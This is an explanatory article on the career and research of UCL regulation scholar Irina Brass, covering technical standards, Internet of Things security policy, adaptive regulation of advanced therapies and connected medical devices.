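# Irina Brass: career and work on regulation, standards and emerging technology

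## Who is Irina Brass, and what has her career been?

Irina Brass is a scholar of regulation at University College London (UCL). She studies how laws and technical standards can keep up with fast-changing technologies, such as connected household devices, medicines based on genes or cells, and artificial intelligence. She works in UCL's Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP). Her title there is Associate Professor in Regulation, Innovation and Public Policy, according to *Irina Brass*, a biography from 2021 or later by the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. She sat on a scientific committee at the EUI and has held senior roles at the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body. Her doctorate was on standards organisations, and much of her later work, including her teaching, also involves them.

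### Laws, regulators' rules and standards

A company that sells an internet-connected door lock has to deal with several kinds of rule. Parliament passes laws, which everyone must obey. A law is often general, so it might require products to be safe but leave much of the detail to others. A regulator, a public body with powers over a particular industry or risk, fills in some of that detail. Its rules bind companies because a law gave it the power to make them. Committees of interested parties write technical standards, which are agreed documents that set out how to make, test or run a product, process or service. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract relies on it.

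The Wiring Regulations, which are a standard despite their name, are an example of how standards are written. According to BSI's announcement of its 2019 standards awards (BSI, 2019), the committee responsible for them has some 60 members from manufacturers, trade associations, safety organisations and non-governmental groups, who often want different things. During work on the 18th edition, there was a dispute over arc fault detectors, which guard against a type of dangerous electrical fault. Some people argued that the evidence for them was too weak. The chair worked with manufacturers to supply more, and the committee eventually agreed to recommend the detectors for certain uses. The edition came out in 2018, about ten years after the 17th.

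*Burden or benefit* (Blanchier, Down and colleagues, 2019), a report for BSI by four of Brass's master's students, distinguishes between standards, regulation and guidelines. It defines a formal standard as voluntary rules for an agreed way of doing something, which experts settle by consensus and a recognised body approves. It defines regulation as a mandatory legal requirement that a government authority enforces, and guidelines as a regulator's explanation of what it expects of the companies it regulates. Its example of guidelines is "Secure by Design", the UK government's guidance on the security of consumer devices.

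A voluntary standard can affect a small supplier much as a law would, because a large buyer can insist on it before signing a contract. Blanchier and colleagues found that small firms avoided working with larger companies because of the standards those companies required.

Standards are also slow to produce. The students report that BSI takes between one and four years to produce a formal standard, and that international standards take longer. A single connected product can fall under several traditional product categories, which leaves gaps between the standards for each. Industry alliances often fill those gaps with de facto standards, which are guidelines that firms adopt widely but no official body has approved. These generally reflect the interests and intellectual property of whoever wrote them. Questions about who writes a technical document and how long it takes therefore quickly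 become questions about public policy, which is the area Brass works in.

### A doctorate on radio spectrum

Brass took her PhD in Government at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). According to EUI, she studied the role of standards-making organisations in defining policy and regulation for the radio spectrum used by mobile phones and other wireless devices.

Radio spectrum is a good example of that kind of influence. Governments decide who may transmit on which frequencies, because transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with one another. But a licence is of little use without phones and masts that work on that band, and engineers in standards committees largely decide how such equipment will behave. A standards body with no legal authority of its own can therefore affect what a government can sensibly permit.

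She kept the interest after moving on to other technologies. In 2019 BSI described her as studying how "epistemic communities", such as national and international standards bodies, arrive at the "consensus knowledge" that supports new policies on the risks of technology. Epistemic communities are groups of experts whose shared knowledge influences policymakers. EUI lists cybersecurity and safety regulation, data protection and competition policy among her other subjects.

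### STEaPP, PETRAS and the posts at UCL

Brass has worked at UCL since 2016. The date comes from *Digital technologies for societal security*, a case study UCL wrote for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research.

STEaPP was then a young department. UCL's engineering faculty set it up in 2013 as it increasingly recognised that the social effects of engineering call for sustained contact with policymakers. It is the only science and policy department in a UK engineering faculty, according to UCL's *Unit-level environment template*, a companion document for the same assessment. Its staff work on topics including energy, cities, digital technologies and science diplomacy. Its Policy Impact Unit helps researchers across the faculty find officials who could use their results.

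Her first post there was in PETRAS (privacy, ethics, trust, reliability, acceptability and security), a consortium of UK universities that works on the security and governance of the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday and industrial objects that sense, compute and communicate over networks. PETRAS began as a research hub, which UCL led through STEaPP. In *Cyber Security of the Internet of Things*, the project record kept by the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the hub's founders argued that a system that is secure but does not protect privacy is unlikely to be accepted. Smart meter readings, for instance, can reveal when people are at home. The founders therefore planned projects in which engineers and social scientists would work with the people who would use the results. BSI was one of the hub's many partners, along with Google, the intelligence agency GCHQ,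 the consumer group Which? and the Church of England.

Brass worked on Standards, Governance and Policy, one of the hub's five research themes. Jason Blackstock of UCL and Madeline Carr, then at Cardiff University, coordinated the theme, and Brass and Leonie Tanczer were its two postdoctoral research associates. Tanczer introduced the team to a mailing list of internet researchers while UCL was taking master's applications for 2017–18. The consortium had nine universities at that point, and later became a national centre of excellence with 16 research institutions and more than 100 partners from business and government. According to UCL, its parent programme has received £25 million in public money since 2019, of which £14 million went to UCL.

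Brass moved to a new academic position at UCL in 2017. The university counts it among seven positions that supported research on emerging technology. The others include those of Carr, who came to UCL also in 2017, and Tanczer, whose position dates from 2018. Most of the small PETRAS policy team thus ended up on UCL's academic staff. UCL describes Brass and all but four of its other recruits of these years in STEaPP and the neighbouring crime science department as early-career researchers. She was an associate professor by the time of the REF submission.

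Brass chaired IoT/1, BSI's committee on the Internet of Things, from 2017 to 2021. In 2020 she joined the committee that advises BSI's board of directors on British Standards. She was also an associate editor of the journal *Frontiers in Political Science*.

Part of her research then turned to medicine. EUI lists her as leader of REG-MEDTECH, a PETRAS project on connected, intelligent medical devices, which exchange data over a network and use software to inform or carry out care. She also led a project on adaptive regulation of advanced biological medicines within the Future Targeted Healthcare Manufacturing Hub, another publicly funded research programme. Adaptive regulation leaves room for revision as evidence about a technology and its risks comes in.

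### Teaching with a standards body

By 2019 Brass was leading three courses on STEaPP's Master of Public Administration (MPA), an interdisciplinary degree for future policymakers. The courses were Public Administration, Introduction to Digital Technologies and Policy, and Risk Assessment and Governance. All three covered standards. She taught how standards support responsible innovation and inform policy, and focused on how standards, policymaking and politics affect one another, a relationship that BSI called underexplored and often misunderstood.

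Brass said, in a comment BSI printed with her award, that "standards matter for the next generation of decision-makers and policy-makers". Standards are an unusual subject for students of public administration, because people tend to see them as the business of technical experts, remote from matters such as consumer protection. But a future official who has never seen how a standards committee works will be badly placed to judge whether a government should rely on the standards such a committee produces.

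Students in the classes used BSI's online collection of standards and worked through its case studies, including one on connected and autonomous vehicles, to see why it is hard to write standards and policies for a new technology. Guest speakers also came from BSI. One of them, a member of a committee on risk management, explained how standards in that field are developed, how committees review them and how organisations apply them.

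Each year Brass also led one of the degree's group projects, in which students work on a policy problem for an outside organisation. In 2019 she supervised four students who studied, for BSI, why small and medium-sized firms (those with fewer than 250 employees) have trouble with standards for the Internet of Things. The project built on a guide to those standards that Brass had written with two co-authors for BSI and PETRAS.

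The students read the literature, attended standards and industry events as observers, ran an online survey that drew 35 responses, and interviewed 12 people. Some students also sat in on standards committees. UCL presents this as an extension of Brass's method of "embedded" research, in which the researcher works inside the organisation under study.

Blanchier and colleagues found that firms used standards to show that they complied with the law, make products safer and more secure, get devices to work together and reassure customers. Many small firms did without formal standards because they saw too little benefit to justify the cost, which could go beyond the price of one document. Standards cite other standards, so a firm that buys one may need several more. Some firms did not know which standards applied to their products, or did not hear about the public consultations where they could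 have commented on drafts. Since a company can sell a device without complying with any particular standard, it was easy to see the whole system as a burden.

The students recommended that BSI offer free previews of standards in plain English and publish real cases in which a standard had saved a company money. They also suggested moving more of the drafting online, with alerts when a consultation opens, so that a firm with few staff could contribute without joining a committee. They wanted BSI to continue its pilot of "agile" standards, which committees would review more often, but suggested a different name, such as "adaptive", the word their supervisor uses for her approach to regulation. Interviewees had found it hard to tell BSI's role as national standards body from its commercial business, which includes selling certification, so the students asked BSI to separate the two more clearly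 in its public material.

The project's 35 responses and 12 interviews are enough to identify obstacles but hardly enough to measure how common they are. BSI staff helped with the survey, so firms that already knew BSI may be overrepresented. BSI's head of industry and government told UCL that BSI finds it difficult to engage with small firms, and that the results were more objective because the students came from outside. The criticism of BSI's commercial side is some evidence that the students felt free to report what they heard.

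In November 2019 BSI gave Brass one of its Standards Makers Awards, for education about standardisation. The award recognises people who bring standards into university courses or promote student projects and research about them. Brass's teaching treated standards as a part of government. Two other lecturers also won the award that year. Cher Li taught standards as part of the economics of innovation at Nottingham University Business School, and Corinne Quinn, at Goldsmiths, had design students subvert the written and visual language of standards in objects of their own.

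Brass chaired a BSI committee at the time and her students had just completed a project for BSI, so the prize came from a close partner. The following year she won the UCL Provost's Education Award for her contribution to research-based teaching and learning, according to EUI.

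## What did Brass find about securing connected devices?

An insecure connected device can harm its owner, and criminals can use it to attack other people. Brass worked on both problems between 2017 and 2021, mostly with colleagues in PETRAS. Much of this research is about how governments, standards bodies and the engineers who run the internet could divide the work of solving these problems.

### How a camera can take down a website

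Suppose a family buys a cheap internet-connected camera and never changes the factory password, which is the same on every camera of that model. Anyone who finds the camera online can log in and watch the house, and may be able to reach other devices on the home network.

In 2016 attackers also used such devices to disrupt internet services. Malicious software called Mirai searched the internet for them, tried a short list of common factory passwords and took control wherever one worked. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to suspect anything. The attackers then made all the captured devices send traffic to one target at the same time, which is known as a distributed denial-of-service attack. Targets included OVH, a French web host, and Dyn, an American company that helped to translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. When Dyn could not keep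 up, people could not reach many popular websites, although nothing was wrong with the sites themselves.

The attack harmed Dyn and its customers, while the camera makers had already sold their products. *Regulating IoT* (Brass, Tanczer and colleagues, 2017) uses these attacks as an example of a market failure. Better security can make a device more expensive and shorten its battery life, so manufacturers have little reason to add it.

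### What governments could do

*Regulating IoT*, a short article, compares policy in the EU and the US. Both promoted "security by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security in from the start, but neither made it compulsory. The principle also drew on standards ranging from encryption on a single device to risk management across a whole company. Committees were writing these standards for one industry at a time, with little sign of agreement on a core set.

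Brass and her co-authors expected the EU and US approaches to diverge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which would apply from 2018, made "data protection by design and by default" mandatory. But nobody had yet written the guidelines for this requirement, so it was unclear whether it would cover something like a camera's password. The US seemed likely to stay with non-binding advice.

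Brass and her co-authors thought that top-down regulation would not be enough, and considered other measures. Governments could pay for security training for their own contractors and for small organisations. They could make it easier for companies and public agencies to share information about threats. They could also reward companies for joining schemes that check their security, which would help insurers estimate the risks.

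These measures would mainly help organisations that already want to be secure. They would do much less to secure the camera, because its maker may be in another country and loses nothing when the camera is used to attack someone else. The market failure that the authors identified is a reason for a binding rule, but they did not say what such a rule should contain.

In the same year, the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) commissioned PETRAS to review what industry and international bodies were recommending. Brass wrote the resulting *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security* with Tanczer, Blythe and four others. Industry generally wanted to regulate itself, while independent security researchers such as Bruce Schneier often wanted binding rules. Companies disagreed about security labels for consumers, partly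 because security is harder to measure than, say, energy use. The review ends with a table of practices that at least two of the reports recommended, including banning default passwords, providing secure software updates, giving people a way to report vulnerabilities and disclosing how long the maker will support a product.

### Many standards and little evidence

Manufacturers that wanted to follow good security practice had to choose between competing versions of it. In *Standardising a Moving Target*, Brass, Tanczer and colleagues (2018) reviewed the main security standards for the Internet of Things, focusing on the UK, the EU and the US. They defined standards broadly, counting government codes of practice and industry guidelines as well as formal documents from bodies like BSI.

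Besides reading the documents, the team held a workshop with PETRAS researchers and partners and ran an online survey with BSI and IoTUK. They asked 26 respondents why they used security standards. The most common reason, at 22.9% of answers, was to get devices and systems to work together. Complying with regulation made up 18.3%, and certification and public tenders 14.5% each. Nearly half of the answers were about satisfying a regulator, a certifier or a public buyer, though a survey this small gives only a hint of what the wider industry thinks.

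Most of the standards were de facto ones from industry alliances. The alliances agreed to some extent on the basics, but they competed and were developing rival schemes for testing and certification. Governments in the EU and the US were beginning to consider firmer measures, such as requiring basic security in the products they buy. Brass and her co-authors saw this as a response to the slow progress of self-regulation.

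The paper identifies two main gaps. The standards differed on what they covered and on how security relates to safety and consumer trust. For instance, a smart lock that a stranger can open over the internet could be said to have a security fault, a safety fault or both. There was also little information about who had adopted the standards, how they applied them and how often anyone reviewed them. This second gap seems harder to close, because a government can choose a minimum level of security but cannot find out whether the choice worked unless someone collects the evidence.

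The number of standards depends a great deal on how one counts them. *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape* (Brass, Pothong and Hasham, 2019), a guide for small firms, describes BSI's attempt. A keyword search of a database of technical rules returned more than 400,000 standards, and a search for a single sector returned more than 50,000. After BSI improved its keywords and had experts check them, it found about 400 for one industry. The larger figures include duplicates and many irrelevant documents, but even 400 is far more than a small company can read. DCMS's *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018), which dealt only with the security of connected devices, covered about 100 documents from nearly 50 organisations.

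In its *IoT Security Standards Gap Analysis* (2018), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found no significant gap in the standards, which seems to contradict Brass's conclusion. But ENISA was matching existing standards to a list of security requirements, whereas Brass and her co-authors wanted to know whether people agreed on a common minimum and whether anyone followed it. Even if a standard exists for every requirement, manufacturers may still not know which ones to use.

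### Chairing a committee and advising small firms

Brass also worked on these problems as chair of BSI's IoT/1 committee, a post that BSI says is elected. During her term, one of the committee's panels provided the UK's contribution to an international standard on privacy by design for consumer products.

Her other BSI committee, the Standards Policy and Strategy Committee, has a broader role. It advises the board on which standards to prioritise and how to involve the people they affect. It also appoints the chairs of technical committees and resolves disputes over developing standards. BSI's list of the committee's members in late 2026 does not include her.

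The guide for small firms came out of Brass's time on the IoT/1 committee. The committee had agreed that such firms had too little say in formal standards, and in July 2018 it held a workshop for them with trade associations, consumer groups and government officials. Brass led the research for the guide, which BSI and PETRAS launched in April 2019, according to StandICT.eu's *Navigating and informing the IoT standards landscape*.

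Many of the firms' difficulties came from depending on other companies. Customers want a security camera to work with the smart home system they already have. A small manufacturer has no guarantee that this system is secure but cannot afford to build its own. ERA, a maker of locks, doors and windows, had this problem when it began to sell connected versions of its products. GTech, which makes vacuum cleaners and e-bikes, was unsure how liability would be divided between itself and the companies whose platforms its products connect to.

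Software updates were another difficulty. A domestic appliance may last five to ten years, and its maker may stop updating the software long before that. Customers ought to know when updates will end before they buy, but a company that prints the date on the box may lose sales to competitors that do not. Consumers mostly bought on price, so firms could not easily recover what they spent on security. Brass and colleagues expected compliance costs to hurt small firms more than established ones.

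The firms wanted an up-to-date, shared record of known vulnerabilities, and standards that dealt with security, safety and privacy together. They also asked for a new regulatory framework with requirements that varied with a product's risk. One possible model was REACH, the EU law that requires chemical companies to collect and assess information about the hazards of their substances. In the DCMS review, by contrast, industry had favoured self-regulation. That review relied on reports from trade associations and large companies such as Intel and Microsoft. A small firm that already spends money on security has more to gain from a law that makes its cheaper rivals do the same.

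The guide's evidence comes largely from one workshop, and firms that attend a BSI event on standards are probably more interested in standards than most firms are. BSI also sells a certification mark for connected devices, so it has a commercial interest in one of the guide's themes, the need for testing and certification. Still, the firms' complaints about price competition fit the explanation for poor security that *Regulating IoT* had given two years earlier.

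### Planning for feedback

The record of vulnerabilities was meant to keep small firms informed about new dangers, but regulators need such information too. In *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things* (2021; first published online in 2020), Brass and Sowell argue that the new rules on device security lacked the feedback needed to keep up with emerging risks. They focus more on how the people in charge of an instrument such as a ban, a certificate or a voluntary code find out whether it is working, whereas discussions of regulation often focus on which instrument to choose.

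Their model combines the knowledge of a central regulator with that of the engineers who run networks and respond to incidents. The regulator knows the law and the market. It can compare the risks of different products, weigh them against the cost of a rule and apply the rule to every seller, but it does not see attacks as they happen. The engineers see the attacks and know which devices are sending malicious traffic and how to block it, but they have no power to make a manufacturer change its product.

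Brass had already studied one such group, the computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs, also called CERTs) that coordinate the response when an organisation or country comes under attack. For *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* (2018), Tanczer, Brass and Carr interviewed members of these teams, which work together across borders through shared technical knowledge and norms. They argue that this is a form of science diplomacy, and that the teams can sometimes cooperate despite political tensions that stop governments from doing so. UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) notes that many national teams also belong to international networks such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

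The engineers' knowledge might not reach a regulator for several reasons. During an attack like the one on Dyn, an operator sees traffic from thousands of numerical addresses. An address can point to a household's internet connection, but it does not reveal which model of camera is behind it. Somebody has to identify the model, and the operator can stop the traffic without knowing it. Even if an engineer identifies the model, there may be no official responsible for receiving the information, and the relevant rule may not be due for revision for years.

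Brass and Sowell's answer is to plan a "knowledge-sharing interface" between the two groups when designing the regulation. They draw on research about planned adaptive regulation, in which the rules provide from the start for the collection of evidence and for occasions to revise them. For the camera, such an arrangement could work like this:

1. Network operators and response teams notice an attack and block what they can.
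2. They identify the products involved and tell the regulator, in a format that everyone has agreed beforehand.
3. The regulator checks whether the products break existing rules. If they do, it can order the maker to fix or withdraw them.
4. If the products comply with the rules and the attack worked anyway, the rules have a weakness. The regulator considers it at the next scheduled review, or sooner if the danger is serious.
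5. The regulator tells the operators what it has changed, and they report whether the attacks decline.

### Who pays, and who has to act?

Step 2 costs money. An operator that spends a week tracing an attack to one brand of camera helps every other network as much as its own, so each operator has a reason to leave the work to others. A government could fund the response teams to do it, but taxpayers would then cover a cost that careless manufacturers created. Charging manufacturers a fee would be fairer, though it is hard to collect from a company that sells from abroad through an online marketplace.

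Information is also of little use unless someone has a duty to act on it. The regulator may learn that a camera is dangerous after its maker has gone out of business. It can then stop shops from selling the camera, but those already in people's homes will remain insecure until their owners unplug them, and the owners may never hear of the problem.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. A manufacturer may want to keep a flaw quiet to protect its reputation or, with better reason, to avoid helping attackers before a fix exists. Response teams depend on information shared in confidence, and may receive less of it if their sources expect a regulator to use it to impose a fine. Carr raised a similar concern at a 2017 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, saying that working closely with intelligence agencies could make a response team less effective, according to Digital Watch's *International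 cooperation between CERTS*. An interface would therefore need rules about who can see a report and what they can use it for. These rules are likely to be harder to agree on than the technical format.

Some critics would give the central regulator a much smaller role. *The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem*, a paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US research centre, argues that uniform rules from above will probably fail because the technology keeps changing. Its author would rather preserve companies' and engineers' ability to adapt. Brass and Sowell also think regulators struggle to keep up, but they want to keep the regulator and give it better information.

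The Mirai attacks support this point. Engineers could block the traffic, but only the manufacturers could stop shipping cameras with a shared password, and they had little reason to do so without a rule. But shared passwords were already a well-known weakness in 2016, and a simple ban would have helped a great deal and needed little revision. Feedback matters more for problems that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and it is unclear how much of the damage from insecure devices comes from those.

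### The British and European laws in late 2026

The UK now has a ban of this kind under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, which have applied to consumer connected products since April 2024. Each product's password must be unique or chosen by the user. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reports of security problems and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. This last duty deals with part of the problem in the 2019 guide, because companies that are honest about their updates no longer compete with others that can lawfully say nothing. But the law doesn't set a minimum length for the update period, so manufacturers can still choose a short one.

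Similar practices appear in the review that Brass co-wrote for DCMS, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the review collected recommendations that others had already made. DCMS later commissioned more research from her department for possible legislation, including *The UK code of practice for consumer IoT Security* by Datta Burton, Tanczer and colleagues, which Brass did not co-write.

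Compared with Brass and Sowell's model, the British regime has a strong central regulator and little planned feedback. Ministers can change the security requirements through regulations, without a new Act. But reports made through the required contact point go to the manufacturer, and the law does not set up a regular channel from network operators to the regulator.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, is closer to the model. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The reports go to ENISA and to a national CSIRT, which gives market surveillance authorities the information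 they need. The CSIRT can delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries if there are good security reasons. ENISA must also report on trends every two years, and the European Commission must evaluate the law by December 2030 and every four years after that.

The Act thus resolves some of the model's open questions. Manufacturers have to report problems and fix their products, largely at their own expense, and response teams have a formal role. But the duty to report falls on the manufacturer, which may be the last to learn that attackers are using its cameras. A network operator that notices an attack can report it voluntarily. The Act's reporting duties apply from September 2026 and most of its other requirements only from December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the reports will lead to better rules.

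## Can medical regulation keep up with new therapies and intelligent devices?

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it must show a regulator that the medicine is safe and works, which usually takes years of trials. Some patients will die in that time. Earlier approval may save some of them, but their doctors will know less about what the medicine does. Brass began her work on this dilemma with advanced therapies, which are medicines based on genes, cells or engineered tissue. She later turned to medical devices that run on software, where the evidence can go out of date after approval.

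### What early approval costs

CAR-T is an advanced therapy for certain blood cancers. Doctors collect some of a patient's immune cells, a laboratory alters them to attack the cancer, and doctors then return them to the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the first two CAR-T products, Kymriah and Yescarta, in 2017, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) followed in 2018.

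De Grandis, Brass and Petersen (2018) use these products to discuss what faster approval involves in *The promise and perils of biotech in personalized healthcare*. Both went through special pathways, in which regulators help companies plan their research and then review the results more quickly. For each, regulators relied on a single phase 2 trial, a fairly small study normally followed by larger ones. The treatments could save people when other therapies had failed, but had severe side effects.

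Small trials can easily miss a danger. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 100, a trial of 75 patients, a normal size for an advanced therapy, has a 47% chance of including no cases. Doctors also learn little from the results about patients unlike those in the trial, which matters if they start to prescribe the product for other conditions.

Some fast approvals depend on surrogate endpoints, which are indirect measures of benefit. For example, a cancer trial might record whether tumours shrink, because it takes much more time to find out whether patients live longer. But a drug can shrink a tumour without prolonging life, and some drugs approved on surrogate endpoints later proved ineffective.

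De Grandis and his co-authors also cite studies of strict review deadlines, which found that decisions made under time pressure were associated with more safety problems once the drugs were on sale. This is only a correlation, and officials may come close to the deadline most often with the drugs that are hardest to judge.

In principle, regulators can make up for limited evidence by requiring more studies after approval, but according to the article, companies had a poor record of carrying these out. A company already selling its product has little incentive to finish a study that might count against it, and hospitals may lack the staff to collect the data.

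Patients with no other treatment may see this differently. The European Cancer Patient Coalition, which represents more than 400 patient groups, supported the EMA's "adaptive pathways", a scheme for approving drugs in stages. It called the scheme the only potentially life-saving procedure for people with rare and ultra-rare cancers, according to *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis*. A five-year trial would finish too late to help someone with a year to live. If a cancer is rare enough, there may never be enough patients for a large trial, so waiting would not produce much better evidence. In reply to critics of surrogate endpoints, the EMA said that some of these endpoints had predicted real benefits and others had not, and that the problem was not specific to its scheme.

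Health insurers and public health systems in several countries opposed the scheme. They feared that it would shift risk from industry to patients, and doubted that companies could recruit enough people for studies after approval. They also have to pay for the therapies, and in the US Kymriah cost $475,000 per patient and Yescarta $373,000. De Grandis and colleagues point out that a health system with a fixed budget may have to cut effective treatments for other patients to afford such prices. De Grandis and colleagues also consider it unfair if the system accepts weak evidence for an expensive new therapy but demands strong evidence for everything else.

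The case for early approval is strongest when a disease kills quickly, no other treatment exists and the benefit is large enough to show up in a small trial. It is much weaker for a modest improvement in a surrogate endpoint. De Grandis, Brass and Petersen think the faster pathways are justified only if regulators can get good evidence after approval and withdraw products that fail.

### Are the EU's rules adaptive, and do they work?

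De Grandis was then a researcher in the Future Targeted Healthcare Manufacturing Hub, which the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded. As part of the hub's work, he and Brass went on to study the EU's rules for advanced therapies with Suzanne Farid, a bioprocess engineer at UCL. They published the study as *Is regulatory innovation fit for purpose?* (De Grandis, Brass and Farid, 2023), which first appeared online in 2022.

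The main EU law on these medicines is a 2007 regulation. Companies apply to the EMA, where a specialist committee assesses the product, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise it for the whole EU. The law also covers patient follow-up after approval.

De Grandis, Brass and Farid concluded that the regime had several of the defining features of an adaptive one. They stress in particular that it has institutionalised processes of planned adaptation, through which regulators can gather, generate and mobilise new evidence about a product and its risks. Regulators gather evidence by collecting what already exists, such as reports of side effects. They generate it by having someone produce what is missing, for example by requiring a further trial. They mobilise it by using it to change a decision. Institutionalised processes are part of the regulator's routine and do not depend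 on an individual official's interest.

The EU's conditional marketing authorisation, for example, lets a company sell a medicine that meets an unmet need before the full evidence is in, but the authorisation lasts only one year at a time. The company must complete specified studies, and the EMA considers the new data at each renewal. Brass and Sowell had wanted similar planned feedback for connected devices, so medicines regulation was well ahead in this respect.

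The three authors nevertheless had two criticisms. First, they thought policymakers should pay more attention to how adaptive rules affect the people and organisations that have to work with them. They need staff and money to adapt, and they face new trade-offs. For instance, a hospital may have to track its patients for years, and a health system has to agree a price before anyone knows how long a treatment's benefit lasts.

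The second criticism is that nobody has a good way to evaluate whether adaptive regulations achieve their stated goals and provide value to the public. Figures in the 2018 article show why counting authorised products is not enough. By the end of 2017, more than 500 European clinical trials of advanced therapies had led to 18 applications and nine authorised products. Companies later withdrew four of the nine from the market, and the nine products had treated only 111 patients in all.

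These figures predate CAR-T in Europe, so they are of little use in judging the regime today. They do suggest that the number of approvals is a poor measure of success. It would be more useful to know how many patients received a treatment, whether it helped them, and how many of the promised studies companies finished on time. Without such measures, an adaptive regime is hard to criticise, because its defenders can always say that the next revision will fix the problem.

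Other scholars doubt that regulators can adapt far enough. *Biomodifying the 'natural'* argues that adaptive regulation lets a regulator perform its existing functions flexibly but can produce only tweaks to standard practice. A medicines agency can ask for different evidence about a gene therapy, but wider questions about what society should do with such technologies are outside its remit.

The European Commission has since proposed amending the 2007 regulation through a new European Biotech Act (Council of the EU working document, 2026). Legislators will have to decide what to change while the regime's results are still hard to judge.

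### Making medicines at the bedside

Most medicines come from factories, where staff test each batch before releasing it. This process is difficult for a treatment made from one patient's cells, and impossible for one that spoils within minutes. The alternative is to make these treatments at the point of care, in or near the hospital.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) proposed rules for this in 2021. It expected many sites to make such products, with no time for the usual laboratory tests or for sign-off by a Qualified Person, the expert who normally certifies each batch. Staff would therefore have to control quality during manufacture and then quickly decide whether to use or reject the product. The agency's consultation ran for six weeks from 12 August 2021 and drew 51 responses, 35 of them from organisations, according to the MHRA's *UK to introduce first-of-its-kind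 framework*.

The Future Targeted Healthcare Manufacturing Hub held a workshop on the proposal with specialists in making cell and gene therapies. Bicudo, Brass and colleagues (2021) summarise the discussion in *The UK's emerging regulatory framework for point-of-care manufacture*. The participants had four main concerns: quality control, standardisation and the use of equipment, a shortage of qualified staff, and the demands on hospitals, which are used to administering medicines but would now have to do some of the manufacturing.

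Until then, hospitals had mostly made such products under exemptions from the normal rules. The EU has a "Hospital Exemption" for advanced therapies, and the UK used a scheme called Specials. Bicudo and Brass (2023), in *Advanced therapies, hospital exemptions, marketing authorizations*, argue that the MHRA's proposal rested on a new rationale, in which point-of-care manufacture would have its own flexible framework instead of depending on exceptions for hospitals.

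The proposal became law, and the regulations took effect on 23 July 2025. According to the MHRA's *Cutting-edge personalised treatments, made while you wait, will deliver specialised care* (2025), a central control site writes the detailed instructions and oversees production, while the final steps take place in hospitals, ambulances or local clinics. Mobile units can make medicines for patients too ill to travel. The MHRA says the UK is the first country with a dedicated legal framework of this kind.

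The agency had already made the proposal that the workshop discussed, so the new law is not evidence of the workshop's influence. But the participants seem to have identified the right problems. In May 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Workforce foresighting report Point of Care CT and WfH* still called for efforts to prepare the workforce that the regulations will need. *Practical guidance for decentralised manufacturing*, by CERSI-AT, a UK centre for regulatory science in advanced therapies, lists quality across sites among the main challenges. Manufacturers also have to show that the process gives comparable results at every site. This is especially hard when the raw material is a patient's own cells, because two batches may differ even if both hospitals did everything correctly.

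### Devices that change after approval

Software can change quickly after a medical device is approved, while an approved medicine stays chemically or biologically much the same. From October 2021 to March 2023, Brass led REG-MEDTECH, a project on this problem in connected, intelligent medical devices, some of which use machine learning. Andrew Mkwashi was the project's research fellow, and BSI and the MHRA were partners.

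The two researchers reviewed the literature and existing standards, interviewed 14 people and held a roundtable with about 45 in April 2022. According to PETRAS's *REG-MEDTECH* (2022), three of these roughly 60 contributors came from device manufacturing. That is few for a study of rules that manufacturers must follow. The project produced a free tool for finding relevant standards and, in September 2022, a white paper with BSI.

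They found that such devices are hard to classify by risk. The class determines how much scrutiny a device gets before sale. In Great Britain, the maker of a low-risk device can generally declare that the device meets the rules, while riskier ones need an independent assessment. The class depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the device to do.

An app for people with diabetes might at first only display readings from a glucose sensor. One update could let it recommend insulin doses, and another could let it control the patient's insulin pump. A mistake that would once have displayed a wrong number could then kill someone. If the app uses machine learning, retraining it on new data may also change its recommendations in ways its developers did not predict. A security flaw might let an attacker alter the dose, even though the manufacturer's intended purpose has not changed. Unpredictable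 learning and security flaws both make classification difficult, according to UCL's announcement of the white paper (2022).

A regulator could avoid the problem by classifying every such app according to the worst that could happen. But then a simple display would need the same expensive assessment as a device that delivers insulin, and small firms might not bother to make simple displays. The regulator could instead classify the app as it is now and check it again when it changes, but someone would have to notice the change.

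The white paper also discusses who should be liable when a device causes harm. The manufacturer, the software developer, the hospital and the patient may each have contributed, for example if the developer issued a security update and the hospital never installed it. New devices often have to work with old hospital systems, which can expose them to attack. Brass and Mkwashi found that regulatory frameworks for these problems were emerging, but that organisations lacked the standards and guidelines to put them into practice.

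### What happens when a device fails

Checks after approval depend on someone, often a doctor or nurse, reporting what goes wrong. On 23 February 2023, REG-MEDTECH held a one-day workshop in London to find out how clinicians deal with faulty or hacked devices. The project's workshop report, *Emerging Digital Technologies in Patient Care* (2023), says that standards, regulations and policies need to take more account of clinicians' daily experience with these devices.

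Straw, Brass, Mkwashi and colleagues (2024) analysed the same workshop in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity and Medical Technology*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Isabel Straw, a doctor and doctoral student at UCL, wrote the first draft, and Brass supervised the study. The workshop had 52 participants from the UK, the EU and the US, including 20 clinicians, 14 academics and six manufacturers or developers. The rest came from standards bodies, public bodies and regulatory consulting.

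After talks and a general discussion, groups worked through six fictitious scenarios based on published cases. In one, intensive care ventilators that adjust their own settings malfunction, and patients go into cardiac arrest while staff cannot interpret the settings. Five people took notes, which the researchers then searched for common themes.

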